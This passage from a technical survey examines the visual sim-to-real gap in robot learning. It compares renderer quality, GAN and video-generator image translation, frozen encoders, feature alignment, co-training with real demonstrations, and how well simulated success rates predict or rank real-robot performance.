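*Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* includes an earlier comparison of image quality and quantity. Each network learned to estimate the positions and orientations of four simple shapes from 30,000 simulated images rendered at one of eight quality levels. On real photographs, the average sideways position error was 4.4 cm without directional lights and 1.4 cm with them. It fell further with better shadows, edge smoothing and a little dither noise, reaching 0.5 cm at the highest level. Edge smoothing alone reduced it from 0.83 to 0.70 cm, which suggests that these networks were sensitive to how a renderer draws edges.

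A high-quality image took 27 milliseconds to render and a low-quality one took 8, so the same computing time could produce either a few high-quality images or many low-quality ones. The paper's abstract recommends a few high-quality images. In the experiments, however, the error fell sharply when a quarter of the images were high-quality, and it showed no clear trend as that share increased further. The low-quality images also had no directional light, so they lacked shading, which is a real cue to an object's orientation. They may have failed as much because of this missing information as because of misleading artefacts.

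Schlachter and colleagues came closer to measuring the renderer gap itself. They used photographs of 25 toys, all painted a uniform matte colour, taken with known camera positions and lighting. They scanned the toys and rendered a matching image for each of 4,050 photographs. They trained one classifier on photographs and another on rendered images, and tested both on photographs. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

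| Training images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Flat colour, no shading | 53.3% |
| Simple shading and approximate shadows | 60.9% |
| Direct light with hard shadows | 66.5% |
| Full light simulation, 1 sample per pixel | 64.4% |
| Full light simulation, 4 samples | 73.1% |
| Full light simulation, 128 samples | 74.7% |
| Photographs | 95.0% |

Going from 4 to 128 samples took 32 times as much computation and added less than 2 points. Even the best renderings left a 20-point gap to photographs of the same toys from the same viewpoints. Because the toys and viewpoints matched, the choice of scenes can't explain the gap, though errors in the scans or the paint settings may explain part of it.

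### Translating simulated images into realistic ones

Engineers can train a network to make simulated images look real instead of improving the renderer by hand. The usual tool is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A generator alters the simulated image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the result from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

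This doesn't require photographs of the simulated scenes, but without them nothing forces the output to show the same scene as the input. The discriminator only checks whether the image could be real. Suppose the simulator shows a can at the left of a bin, and the generator removes the can because it can't draw one convincingly. The discriminator accepts the picture of an empty bin, but the recorded action still reaches to the left and earns a reward. The policy is then trained to reach for a can that isn't in the image.

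CycleGAN adds a second generator that translates in the opposite direction. If G turns a simulated image x into a realistic one and F turns a real image y into a simulated one, the loss is

L = L_GAN(G) + L_GAN(F) + λ·( ‖F(G(x)) − x‖² + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖² )

The GAN terms reward realistic output. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes differences between the original image and the result of translating it to the other domain and back. This makes the first translation less likely to remove the can, since F has to restore it in the right place.

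The extra term is only a partial remedy. In *RL-CycleGAN*, Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020) found that a CycleGAN still occasionally deleted objects or added new ones. They also warn that G may hide the information F needs, or change the scene in a way that F has learned to reverse. For the first risk they cite a 2017 paper by Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. Steganography means concealing a message in something that looks ordinary. Pixel changes too faint to see could record where the can was.

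### Keeping what the task needs

RL-CycleGAN uses the grasping task to decide what the generator must preserve. Rao and colleagues train a Q-function for simulated images and another for real ones alongside the generators. For an action a, they compute three estimates of the future reward:

- q = Q_sim(x, a) for the simulated image
- q′ = Q_real(G(x), a) for its realistic version
- q″ = Q_sim(F(G(x)), a) for the version translated back

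All three images should show the same scene, so the estimates should agree. The loss therefore includes

(q − q′)² + (q − q″)² + (q′ − q″)²

and the same terms for each real image and its two translations. Changing the colour of the bin has little effect on these terms, but deleting the can changes the chance of a successful grasp and raises the loss.

This loss protects whatever the Q-functions currently use, which may include shortcuts. If Q_sim estimates the mug's orientation from the baked-in bright spot, removing the spot changes the estimate, so the loss discourages the generator from removing it. Training on real images as well should weaken this effect, but Rao and colleagues' experiments don't test for it.

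*RetinaGAN* (Ho, Rao and colleagues, 2020) uses an object detector instead. It trains the detector on simulated and real images, freezes it, and penalises the generators when the detected boxes or object types change during translation. The detector doesn't depend on a particular task, so the researchers could reuse the same translation network for pushing a bottle, and 90% of real attempts succeeded. But training the detector took about 81,000 labelled real images. The penalty also preserves only details that affect the detector's boxes and labels, so a bottle's cap or handle could change while its box stays the same.

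### Translating every image to a plain style

James and colleagues' method, RCAN, works in the opposite direction, translating real images into a plain simulated style. This style has fixed lighting and uniform colours for the arm, tray and background. The simulator renders each scene twice, once in the plain style and once with random textures and lights. A network learns to turn the random version into the plain one, and the grasping policy trains on images in the plain style. On the robot, the same network translates each camera image before passing it to the policy.

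The simulator supplies exact pairs of input and correct output images, so the loss can compare the network's output with the correct image pixel by pixel, and training the network requires no real images. Separating translation from control also means that the translation network handles the varied appearance and the policy mainly has to learn grasping. Because the translation network's output is an image, an engineer can spot some of its mistakes by eye.

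However, the translation network can also overfit to the training renderer. It trains on images with random ξ but the same φ, and James and colleagues report that it drew the gripper noticeably better from randomised renderings than from camera images. A policy trained on real grasps could detect that the closed gripper was empty and try again. With RCAN, small artefacts in the translated image were hard to tell from a small object in the gripper, so the robot rarely tried again. It resumed retrying after 5,000 real grasps, perhaps because the policy also received the original camera image and could learn when to rely on it.

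### Grasping results

The next table combines three studies. The first column of results comes from James and colleagues and from Rao and colleagues, who tested Kuka arms that were allowed to pick up any object from a bin. The second comes from Ho and colleagues, who tested robots that had to pick up a particular cup, can or bottle. None of the grasping policies trained directly on real grasps.

| Training method | Any object | Chosen object |
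|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 21% | 19% |
| Randomised simulation | 33–37% | 41% |
| Ordinary GAN | 29% | – |
| CycleGAN | 61% | 68% |
| GraspGAN, which also preserves object outlines | 63% | – |
| RL-CycleGAN | 70% | 69% |
| RetinaGAN | – | 80% |
| RCAN | 70% | – |

Every reported success rate in simulation was at least 92%, so those rates would not have revealed these differences. The ordinary GAN did worse than randomisation, probably because it often added or deleted objects and blurred the gripper's position.

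The comparison with randomisation somewhat favours the GANs, because they learned from images of real grasping attempts, 580,000 for picking up any object and 135,000 for picking up chosen objects. RCAN did about twice as well as direct randomisation without such data. That advantage shrank after 5,000 real grasps, when RCAN reached 91% and the policies trained directly on randomised images reached 77% to 85%.

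Ho and colleagues say that RetinaGAN beat the other translation methods by more than two standard deviations. But each score comes from 90 attempts, and counting the uncertainty in both scores makes the 11-point difference from RL-CycleGAN about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could account for it. RL-CycleGAN may also have been at a disadvantage because the version they used had learned to preserve what matters for grasping any object, while the robot had to pick a particular one.

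### A learned generator is also a renderer

A policy that trains on translated images sees

x′ = G(R(s, ξ; φ))

G's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so they belong to φ. Any regular trace that G leaves in its images can become a shortcut, as a flaw in a 3D model can. Hidden patterns of the kind Rao and colleagues warn about would be particularly harmful, because they encode exactly the information the policy needs. A pattern that records a deleted can's position would let the policy earn its reward in training, but a real camera would not produce that pattern.

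The grasping policies often succeeded on real camera images, so they didn't depend entirely on such patterns. The results don't show how many of the remaining failures came from artefacts of the generator. One test would be to translate new simulated scenes with a generator from a separate training run and check whether the policy's success rate drops. Slight blurring or compression might also erase a hidden pattern, but it would remove some genuine detail.

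Schlachter and colleagues have indirect evidence on this question. They trained GANs to refine their toy images, using each toy's known shape as an extra input so that the refinement changed only the shading. They then trained classifiers on the refined images. With the best single GAN, accuracy on photographs was 77.7%. When they refined every image with each of ten GANs and trained on all the results, accuracy rose to 87.3%. The scenes were the same, so the improvement came from more varied shading, more training images or both. Using ten GANs moves their individual quirks from φ into ξ, which may be why accuracy improved.

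Some of the most useful GAN images were less realistic than others, with exaggerated edges, shadows and reflections. A classifier trained on real photographs ranked the GANs, so the method needed labelled photographs, but the GAN images didn't have to look right to a person.

Ho and colleagues likewise used several RetinaGANs together to add visual variety for a door-opening robot, and they report 97% success. A later article by the same group, *Toward Generalized Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robot Learning* (Ho and Rao, 2021), reports "over 93%", compared with 75% or less for the alternatives.

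### Video generators

*RoboRender* replaces most of the renderer with a video generator trained on about 130,000 clips of real robots. The generator takes the simulated depth video, a text description of the scene and a rendering of the robot, and adds materials, light and background. The recorded actions remain correct because the simulator still supplies the geometry and movements. The policy, π0.5, trains on the generated videos and then works directly on camera images.

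On eight real tasks with ten attempts each, policies trained on raw renderings succeeded in 8 of 80 attempts, those trained with random textures and lights in 16, and those trained on generated video in 57. The difference was clearest for opening a fridge and opening a drawer, where the policies trained on generated video succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts and the others in none. A handle that matches the door is easy to miss, and random textures seldom produce such a match.

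Not all of this improvement comes from realism. For four pick-and-place tasks, the generated videos included extra objects, while the other training sets had no clutter. In real tests with a clear table, success rates were 48% with raw renderings, 70% with randomisation and 80% with generated video. With clutter, they were 20%, 33% and 68%. Much of the advantage in clutter may therefore come from having seen clutter in training.

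Variety also mattered for the realistic generated videos when demonstrations were scarce. With half the simulated demonstrations, the policies never opened the fridge or drawer when each demonstration had one video, but they succeeded in 65% of attempts when each had two videos with different descriptions.

The choice of generator had a large effect. All three generators made training videos from the same simulated demonstrations of opening the fridge and drawer. Policies trained on videos from Wan-Fun-Control succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts, compared with 3 of 20 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5 and 16 of 20 for RoboRender. Wan-Fun-Control and Cosmos-Transfer2.5 often drew the same object differently in each camera view. Their policies may have failed because they learned from such artefacts, or because the videos didn't preserve the handles. The robot trials don't distinguish these explanations.

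Some traces of the original renderer also remain in RoboRender's videos. The depth video carries over any holes or bumps in the 3D models, and the image of the robot comes straight from the simulator. *RoboRender* argues that robots look simple enough that using the simulator's image doesn't matter much, and policies for two robots absent from the generator's training data succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. A generator's own errors can also be harmful, as DiffuDepGrasp's results showed for depth images.

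### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

A reconstruction from photographs, such as a Gaussian splat, gets its colours from a real camera, but it still has baked-in lighting, as a photogrammetry mesh does, and views far from the original camera positions can contain smears or holes. *RoboRender* adds that every scene needs its own capture and preparation, and that the geometry may be too inaccurate for objects the robot has to touch. Wang and colleagues' humanoid worked in the real rooms they had scanned for its training, so these artefacts don't always prevent transfer, though that result doesn't show whether the policy relied on any of them.

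Reconstructions make this easier to test than most simulators do. An engineer can leave some photographs out of the reconstruction, render the scene from the same camera positions, and give the policy both the photographs and the rendered images. Each pair shows the same objects from the same viewpoint under the same light, so any large difference in the policy's actions points to artefacts in the reconstruction or camera effects missing from it.

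## Reducing it by changing what the network learns

Engineers can also restrict what the network learns from the training images. They can freeze the layers that process the image, give the policy depth or object positions instead of colours, penalise features that differ between simulation and reality, or add real examples.

### Freezing layers trained on photographs

Many vision networks consist of an encoder, which turns an image into a set of features, and later layers that turn these features into an output. Engineers often start from an encoder that has already learned from photographs. If they freeze it, its weights stay fixed and the output for a rendered image is

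π(x) = g_θ( F(R(s, ξ; φ)) )

where F is the frozen encoder and training changes only the later layers g_θ. The encoder then can't develop new filters for renderer artefacts. If F discards an artefact, g_θ can't use it either. But photographs contain highlights too, so F probably preserves the bright spot on the mug, and g_θ can still learn to rely on it.

Lepetit, Hinterstoisser and colleagues (2017), in *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning*, tested freezing on detectors for ten particular objects. They scanned the objects, drew them with a simple renderer and placed the results on photographs of cluttered scenes. The encoders had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet. The test images came from two real cameras, about 1,000 from each. The table gives mean average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

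| Camera and encoder | Renderings, all layers trained | Renderings, encoder frozen | Real training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGrey, InceptionResnet | 0.374 | 0.725 | 0.764 |
| PtGrey, Resnet101 | 0.243 | 0.687 | 0.742 |
| Asus, InceptionResnet | 0.000 | 0.617 | 0.719 |
| Asus, Resnet101 | 0.000 | 0.171 | 0.681 |

Freezing helped in every case, but the detector's score ranged from a quarter to 95% of what it achieved when trained on real images.

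To find out why freezing helps, Lepetit and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of images, each consisting of a photograph of an object and the same photograph with a rendering drawn over the object in the same pose. The frozen encoder produced more similar features for the two images than an encoder trained further on renderings did. This fits the idea that further training makes an encoder more sensitive to the renderer, but it is not conclusive, because training can also change the overall scale of the features and therefore the distances between them.

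The renderer still mattered after freezing, since blurring the rendered object and its border with the background raised the scores considerably. The frozen features evidently preserved enough of the crisp border to affect what the later layers learned.

### Why another study found the opposite

*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* reports that freezing the pretrained weights made its car detector worse. Both studies used Faster R-CNN with an InceptionResnet encoder and ImageNet pretraining in their main experiments, so the choice of network is unlikely to explain their different results.

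One difference is that training of the car detectors stopped once their score on real test images no longer improved, and the paper reports only the best results. In the mug example, the real-world error also falls at first and rises later, so stopping at the right moment avoids much of that rise. An engineer without labelled real images can't tell when to stop.

Lepetit and colleagues' results offer some support for this explanation. They trained detectors with frozen encoders, then unfroze the encoders and continued training. For the PtGrey camera and InceptionResnet, the final score was 0.426 when they unfroze the encoder after 400,000 steps, 0.514 after 900,000 and 0.709 after 1.2 million. If all the runs ended at about the same step, the encoders unfrozen last had the least time to change. Lepetit and colleagues describe the drop in score from unfreezing after 1.2 million steps as significant,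 which fits the Asus camera (from 0.617 to 0.061) but hardly fits the PtGrey (from 0.725 to 0.709).

The training images differed too. Lepetit and colleagues kept each object's real texture and varied the light and material only slightly. The car images combined 36 car models with 8,000 random textures, up to twelve lights and distracting shapes. This variety leaves the encoder fewer regularities to overfit to, so training it may do less harm. The tasks could also matter, since features from ordinary photographs may be enough to recognise ten known objects but not small cars in street scenes.

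Neither study separates these explanations. A direct test would train frozen and unfrozen encoders on both kinds of images and decide in advance when to stop training. Until someone does this, freezing the encoder looks safer for an engineer who has narrow synthetic data and no real images to check against.

Pretraining can help even when later training updates every weight. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, the car detector scored 78.1 out of 100 when it started from ImageNet weights and 83.7 from weights trained on COCO, a set of photographs with labelled objects, including cars. The COCO weights scored 56.1 without training on synthetic images, so those images also contributed.

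### Frozen encoders in recent robot policies

In *GeoLoco*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid in simulation to climb stairs and step over gaps using a single colour camera. They froze the encoder of Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates distances from one image, and took features from three of its twelve layers. An attention layer then weights the parts of the image according to the robot's current posture and movement.

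They also trained the network to estimate the robot's velocity v and the heights h of 99 points on the ground ahead:

L = L_RL + λ_v · ‖v̂ − v‖² + λ_h · ‖ĥ − h‖²

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss and v̂ and ĥ are the estimates. The height term encourages the network to represent the shape of the ground instead of its texture. However, a renderer artefact that reveals the height of a step also lowers this term, so the term can't tell the artefact from a genuine cue.

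On the real robot, the policy with the frozen encoder succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts on the stairs and 7 of 10 at the gap. A policy with a small convolutional encoder trained from scratch succeeded in 4 of 10 at each. But the second policy was already worse on hard simulated terrain, where it succeeded on 28% of the stairs and 18% of the gaps, compared with 66% and 50% for the first. Neither policy had a lower success rate on the robot than on this simulated terrain. The frozen encoder may therefore have helped the policy learn the task without reducing the visual gap between simulation and reality.

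Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the individual parts of their method only in simulation. Success fell from 86.4% to 66.1% with DINOv2, an encoder not specialised for depth, and to 74.2% without the height term. Since the test images came from the training renderer, these drops aren't evidence about overfitting to it. Freezing the encoder also preserves any flaws it already has. For example, an encoder that learned depth partly from rendered images may have overfitted to their renderer.

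A compromise is to freeze most of the encoder and add small trainable parts. In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) add low-rank adapters to the last four blocks of the pretrained encoder DINOv3. An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where W stays frozen and the product BA has rank at most 8. This limits how far the encoder can adapt to the training images, but Liu and Kim's team did not compare it with freezing or training the whole encoder.

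### Depth, masks and object positions as inputs

A policy that never receives colours can't rely directly on a baked-in highlight or a wrong material. Some policies therefore take a depth map, a mask that assigns each pixel to an object, or the position and orientation of the object. During training, the simulator can supply this input h exactly. On the robot, a sensor or a second network M has to estimate it:

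- in simulation: action = π(h)
- on the robot: action = π(M(x)) = π(h + e), where e is the estimation error

A network trained on rendered images can overfit to the renderer instead of learning the policy. For example, Andrychowicz and colleagues' pose estimator and James and colleagues' translation network did worse on camera images than on rendered ones.

An estimator trained on photographs avoids this problem, but the policy can still rely on h being exact. Rasool and colleagues found this when depth readings went missing. Training the policy on M's estimates instead of h gets it used to errors, but M's errors may be smaller on rendered images than on real ones.

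Results on a real robot arm suggest that depth narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025), Cheng, Ma and colleagues trained some policies on colour images and others on point clouds, which are sets of 3D points computed from a depth camera's output. On three tasks in familiar conditions, policies trained only on simulated images never succeeded. Those trained only on simulated point clouds succeeded 13% of the time on average, compared with 43% for policies trained only on real point clouds.

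### Aligning features from simulated and real images

If engineers have some real images, they can train the encoder to produce similar features in both domains. One way is adversarial training, in which a classifier D learns to tell simulated from real features while the encoder learns to prevent this. The encoder F and the policy π minimise

L_task(F, π) − λ · L_domain(F, D)

where L_domain is the classifier's loss, which the classifier itself tries to minimise, as in a GAN. The real images don't need labels.

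But matching only the overall distributions can remove useful information. If the mug is usually on the left in the simulated images and on the right in the real ones, the network can make the two sets of features more alike by hiding the mug's position. Matching can also leave a shortcut intact if it looks the same in both domains, as the position of the bright spot does. If simulation and reality require different actions for the same image, complete alignment can cause errors.

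Cheng and colleagues address these problems by matching features together with the robot's posture. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to pair up two sets of points. For simulated image i and real image j, with features f and robot postures p, the cost of a pair is

C_ij = a₁ · d(f_i, f_j) + a₂ · d(p_i, p_j)

where d is a distance and a₁ and a₂ are weights. Training repeats these steps:

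1. Draw images from simulated and real demonstrations with similar movements.
2. Compute the cost of every simulated–real pair.
3. Find the plan Π, whose entry Π_ij gives how strongly to match images i and j.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the total cost of the matched pairs, while also training the policy to imitate the demonstrations.

The plan minimises

Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij + ε · Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij + τ · KL(Π1 ‖ u) + τ · KL(Πᵀ1 ‖ v)

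The first sum is the cost of the matches, and the second spreads them out so that the plan is quick to compute. Π1 and Πᵀ1 give the total matching weight of each simulated and each real image. The KL terms penalise departures from the usual equal weights, u and v, but let the plan leave some images largely unmatched, which matters because the simulated data cover many situations that the real data don't.

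In principle, including the posture also helps against the bright spot. With normally distributed noise and squared distances, matching the spot's position alone incurs no penalty in the mug example, but matching it together with the mug's orientation incurs a penalty of about 1.0, as large as the variance of the orientation. Dropping the spot removes this penalty. This works only if the robot's posture reflects the mug's orientation, as it does when the gripper is about to grasp the handle.

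Cheng and colleagues used 20 to 25 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones for each of the three tasks with colour images. Their new conditions were object positions or textures that did not occur in the real demonstrations. The average success rates on the real robot were:

| Training | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data only | 0% | 0% |
| Real data only | 47% | 0% |
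| Co-training | 53% | 10% |
| Co-training with optimal transport | 73% | 40% |

The published rates are consistent with ten attempts per task. If that is right, the 20-point gain in familiar conditions is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The 30-point gain in new conditions is nearly three times its standard error.

Another comparison of the methods used two simulated domains whose images differed in camera view or table texture. In familiar conditions, aligning only the average features succeeded 50% of the time, plain co-training 71% and optimal transport 78%. Aligning features without regard to the robot's behaviour may therefore reduce success. For object positions with no demonstrations in the target domain, optimal transport raised success from 51% to 63% when the texture differed, but only from 6% to 11% when the view differed.

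Unlike Slaoui and colleagues' penalty, optimal transport uses real images, so it can expose differences that the renderer never varies.

### Adding real demonstrations

Real data can weaken a shortcut directly because the shortcut no longer predicts the right action. In co-training, the loss is usually

L = α · L_sim + (1 − α) · L_real

where α is the share of simulated data. For the linear predictor in the mug example, with unlimited data of both kinds, the best weights are:

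| Simulated share α | Weight on handle | Weight on spot | Error in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

This suggests using mostly real data, but Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, got their best result on a cup-moving task with 99% simulated data, and an equal mix did worse. They had only 20 real demonstrations, which may be too few to teach the task alone. A deep network can also tell simulated images from real ones and use different cues for each. If the linear predictor could do this, its error in reality would be 0.50 for any mixture that includes real data. The network would still contain the shortcut but would not use it on the robot. Some real data was still essential, and success on the cup task fell from 95% to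 as low as 60% when the simulated share rose above 99%.

Maddukuri and colleagues tested co-training on three kitchen tasks with a robot arm and three tabletop tasks with a humanoid. Some of their simulated data came from "digital cousins", which have the same robot, goal and types of object as the real task but don't copy the real scene exactly. The rest came from existing simulations of other scenes and tasks. The average success rates were:

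| Training data | All six tasks | Without the door task |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 45% | 52% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81% | 78% |
| Real and existing simulations | 77% | 68% |
| All three | 83% | 80% |

A good part of the gain comes from closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Each rate is the best of three checkpoints, with 10 to 36 attempts per checkpoint, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

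The recipe is to build a digital cousin, roughly match its camera to the real one, generate far more simulated than real demonstrations, and tune α. Leaving the simulated camera in its default position lowered success from 67% to 56% on one task and from 95% to 70% on another. The match did not have to be perfect, since the humanoid's real camera had a fisheye lens and the simulated one did not.

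These comparisons show that simulated data helped despite any artefacts. But Maddukuri and colleagues did not test policies trained only in simulation, so their results don't reveal how much the real data reduced overfitting to the renderer. A test of visual realism is more informative. They used a video generator to make the simulated cup demonstrations look more realistic, then trained with 20 real demonstrations and different numbers of simulated ones:

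| Simulated demonstrations | Original rendering | More realistic video |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% | 70% |
| 100 | 73% | 80% |
| 200 | 85% | 88% |
| 500 | 88% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% |

The rendering mattered less as the simulated data grew, perhaps because the policy learned the task well enough to succeed despite the remaining visual differences. But at 95% there was also little room for improvement, and with about 20 attempts per checkpoint, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

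Engineers can also train a network on simulated data first and real data second. The car detector in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* scored 98.5 after training on synthetic images and then 6,000 real ones, compared with 96.4 after training on the real images alone. In *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation*, Kamat, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for two many-fingered hands on 75 hours of simulated demonstrations, then on one to two hours of real demonstrations per task. They kept the image encoder frozen during the simulated stage. Average progress through five real tasks was 77%, compared with 59% without the simulated stage. Three other versions of the policy, with less memory or longer planned movements, gained 3 points or less, so the benefit depended heavily on the policy's design. The team did not compare this order of training with co-training.

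### Simulator accuracy and demonstrated behaviour

Simulated demonstrations can differ from real ones in how the robot moves and in how the scene looks. Liu, Kim and colleagues varied these differences separately, using a robot that picked objects from a moving conveyor belt and sorted them by colour. They built an accurate simulation with calibrated cameras, measured lens blur, and robot controllers fitted to recordings, and a rough one with nominal or hand-measured values. They adapted human demonstrations to produce human-like movements and used planning software to generate the other movements.

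Each policy trained on 100 real demonstrations, and all but one also used about 1,500 simulated ones. The tests included new lighting, belt speeds and objects that were absent from the real demonstrations but present in simulation:

| Simulated data | Familiar conditions (of 24) | New conditions (of 26) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Rough world, planned movements | 18 | 11 | 29 |
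| Rough world, human-like movements | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Accurate world, planned movements | 21 | 17 | 38 |
| Accurate world, human-like movements | 23 | 20 | 43 |

On average, the accurate world added 18 points and human-like movements added 10. The first gain is almost three times its standard error, but the second is only 1.6 times its own. Liu, Kim and colleagues caution that many of the differences between individual policies are within the margin of error.

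All four simulated datasets used the same randomisation of appearance, but under red light the policy trained with the accurate world and human-like movements succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts, and the one trained with the rough world and planned movements succeeded in none. So randomised lighting in simulation may help on the robot only if the rest of the simulation is close enough to reality.

This experiment does not isolate the effect of the renderer, because both worlds used the same one and the camera settings changed together with the robot's layout and control. In another test, Liu, Kim and colleagues made the simulated images more realistic with a video generator and trained policies on 25 real and 75 simulated demonstrations. These policies succeeded in 17 of 24 attempts with either kind of movement, about the same as the 16 of 24 for policies trained on 100 real demonstrations. The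 team did not train on the same mixture without the video generator, so it is unclear how much the added realism contributed.

Pretraining on other robot data seems to make simulator accuracy less important. For a pretrained policy with two billion parameters, the best simulated data raised the total from 28 to 45 out of 50, and the roughest raised it to 40. Training on 1,000 real demonstrations instead gave 41.

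Co-trained policies may still use behaviour learned in simulation in unfamiliar situations. In one run, the robot approached an object much as a human operator would and missed it. It then chased the object along the belt with a fast, direct movement typical of the planning software. Liu, Kim and colleagues present such runs as illustrations because they chose them by hand and could not reliably trace an action to simulated or real data. If their interpretation is right, a shortcut learned from the renderer could also return in situations that the real demonstrations don't cover.

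## What a score in simulation says about a real sensor

An engineer can use a simulated success rate to predict the real one, or only to choose between policies. Choosing requires less accuracy, because scores that are all 30 points too high still rank the policies correctly. Overfitting to the renderer can make the scores unreliable for both purposes, because it raises each policy's simulated score by a different amount, depending on how much that policy relies on rendering artefacts.

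### How far success falls

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, sent a wheeled robot into six unfamiliar homes to find objects such as a couch or a toilet. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the object, in at most 200 steps and with no more than 20 collisions. They ran three systems, 60 attempts each:

- The classical system marks objects in the camera image with a network trained on photographs, enters them on a top-down map, and heads for the nearest unexplored area until the target appears.
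- The modular system builds the same map, but a policy trained in simulation looks at the map and chooses where to search.
- The end-to-end system is a policy trained in simulation that turns colour images, depth and object markings directly into movements.

| System | Simulated benchmark | Six real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

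The end-to-end row combines two different policies. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions of that system and tried each one ten times in one of the homes:

| End-to-end version | Simulated benchmark | Scan of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: benchmark's camera settings | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| 2: robot's camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| 3: as 2, with object marking learned from photographs | 61% | 60% | 10% |
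| 4: as 3, without reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% |

Only version 4 was tested in all six homes, and its success rate fell from 48% in simulation to 23% on the robot. The version that scored 77% in simulation never succeeded on the robot. The simulated benchmark also allowed 500 steps, compared with 200 on the robot. But only 8 of the 46 real failures reached the step limit without too many collisions, and if extra time had turned all eight into successes, the success rate would still have been only 37%.

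Gervet and colleagues blame the images. Their best evidence comes from the object-marking networks, which they tested on still images, so motion could not affect the scores. A network trained on simulated images had a mean average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. One trained on photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. The modular policy avoids the problem because a map of a home looks much the same in simulation and in reality.

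The comparison between whole systems is less conclusive. The modular system also replans its route at every step, which should help it cope with imprecise wheels, and the end-to-end policy had trained with perfect depth readings. When Gervet and colleagues added the simulator's standard depth noise to training, the policy did worse on the robot, which suggests that the simulated noise did not match the noise from the robot's camera.

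The modular system's good result doesn't mean that the simulator was accurate. More than half of its simulated failures came from wrongly marked objects, often because flaws in the scans had made them unrecognisable. None of its six real failures had that cause, and five came from noisy depth readings or reflections in a TV screen. Of the 1,093 simulated episodes, 157 were also counted as successes because the robot had found a correct object that the scan's labels left out. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 81% to 67%.

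### Recent results for robot hands

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *DEXTERA*, built simulated copies of real workspaces, each from a single photograph and some calibration measurements. They trained six kinds of policy to control many-fingered hands on 13 combinations of task and robot, with 100 simulated and 20 real attempts per combination. Five kinds learned from simulated and real demonstrations, and one learned by reinforcement learning in simulation. The average success rates were:

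| Policy | Training data | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulated and real | 64.8% | 56.5% |
| ACT | Simulated and real | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | Simulated and real | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | Simulated | 44.5% | 17.3% |
| OpenVLA | Simulated and real | 28.4% | 13.8% |
| BC-RNN | Simulated and real | 22.0% | 11.2% |

For six of the combinations, they also trained π0.5, ACT and Diffusion Policy on simulated demonstrations alone. These policies averaged 62.4% in simulation and 29.2% on the robots. Adding real demonstrations raised the averages to 67.3% in simulation and 61.9% on the robots. An engineer who saw only the gain of about 5 points in simulation would have had little reason to collect the real data.

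To check the physics, Wu and colleagues took movements that had succeeded in simulation and replayed them on the robots, without a policy choosing the actions. Of 390 replays, 343 (88%) succeeded. If the policies' own movements had transferred equally well, the physics alone would have lowered the success rate from 62.4% to about 55%. The other 26 percentage points of the drop would then come from the images and from how the policies react to small errors. This estimate is rough because the replays covered all 13 combinations and used movements adapted from human demonstrations. All 30 replays of closing a laptop with the two-armed robot worked, but the reinforcement-learning policy's success rate on that task fell from 96% in simulation to 30% on the robot.

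Real success therefore ranged from 9 points above the simulated score, for the modular navigator, to 77 points below it, for the first end-to-end version. The drop can vary widely even for one policy design in one simulator, as it did between Jin and colleagues' bowl and hammer tasks, so no standard amount can be subtracted from a simulated score to get the real one.

### Measuring whether simulation ranks policies correctly

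Researchers use several measures to compare N policies with simulated scores Sᵢ and real scores Rᵢ. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line:

r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[ Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² ]

where S̄ and R̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, even if every real score is far below the simulated one. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks, so it measures only whether the order is right.

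The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes into account how much each ranking mistake matters. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, define it as

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[ simulation puts i and j in the wrong order ]

The last factor is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 50% and 45% of the time on the robot. One simulator swaps the second and third, and another swaps the first and second. Spearman correlation is 0.5 for both simulators, but the MMRV is 0.03 for the first, which swaps two policies with similar success rates, and 0.20 for the second, which would lead an engineer to choose a policy that succeeds 30 percentage points less often.

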